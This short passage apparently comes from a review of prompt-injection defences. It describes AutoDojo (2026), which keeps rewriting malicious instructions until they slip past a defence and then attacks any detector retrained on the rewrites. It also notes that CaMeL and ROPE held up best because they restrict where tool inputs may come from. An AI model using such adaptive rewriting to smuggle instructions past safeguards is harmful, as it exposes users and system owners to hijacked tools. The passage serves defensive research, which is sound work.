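*AutoDojo* (2026) automatically rewrites malicious instructions until they get past the defence in place. If the defender trains a detector on the rewritten instructions, the program can start again against the new detector. The two defences that held up best, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the inputs to a model's tools may come from rather than trying to recognise malicious text, so rewording an instruction doesn't give it access to a tool.
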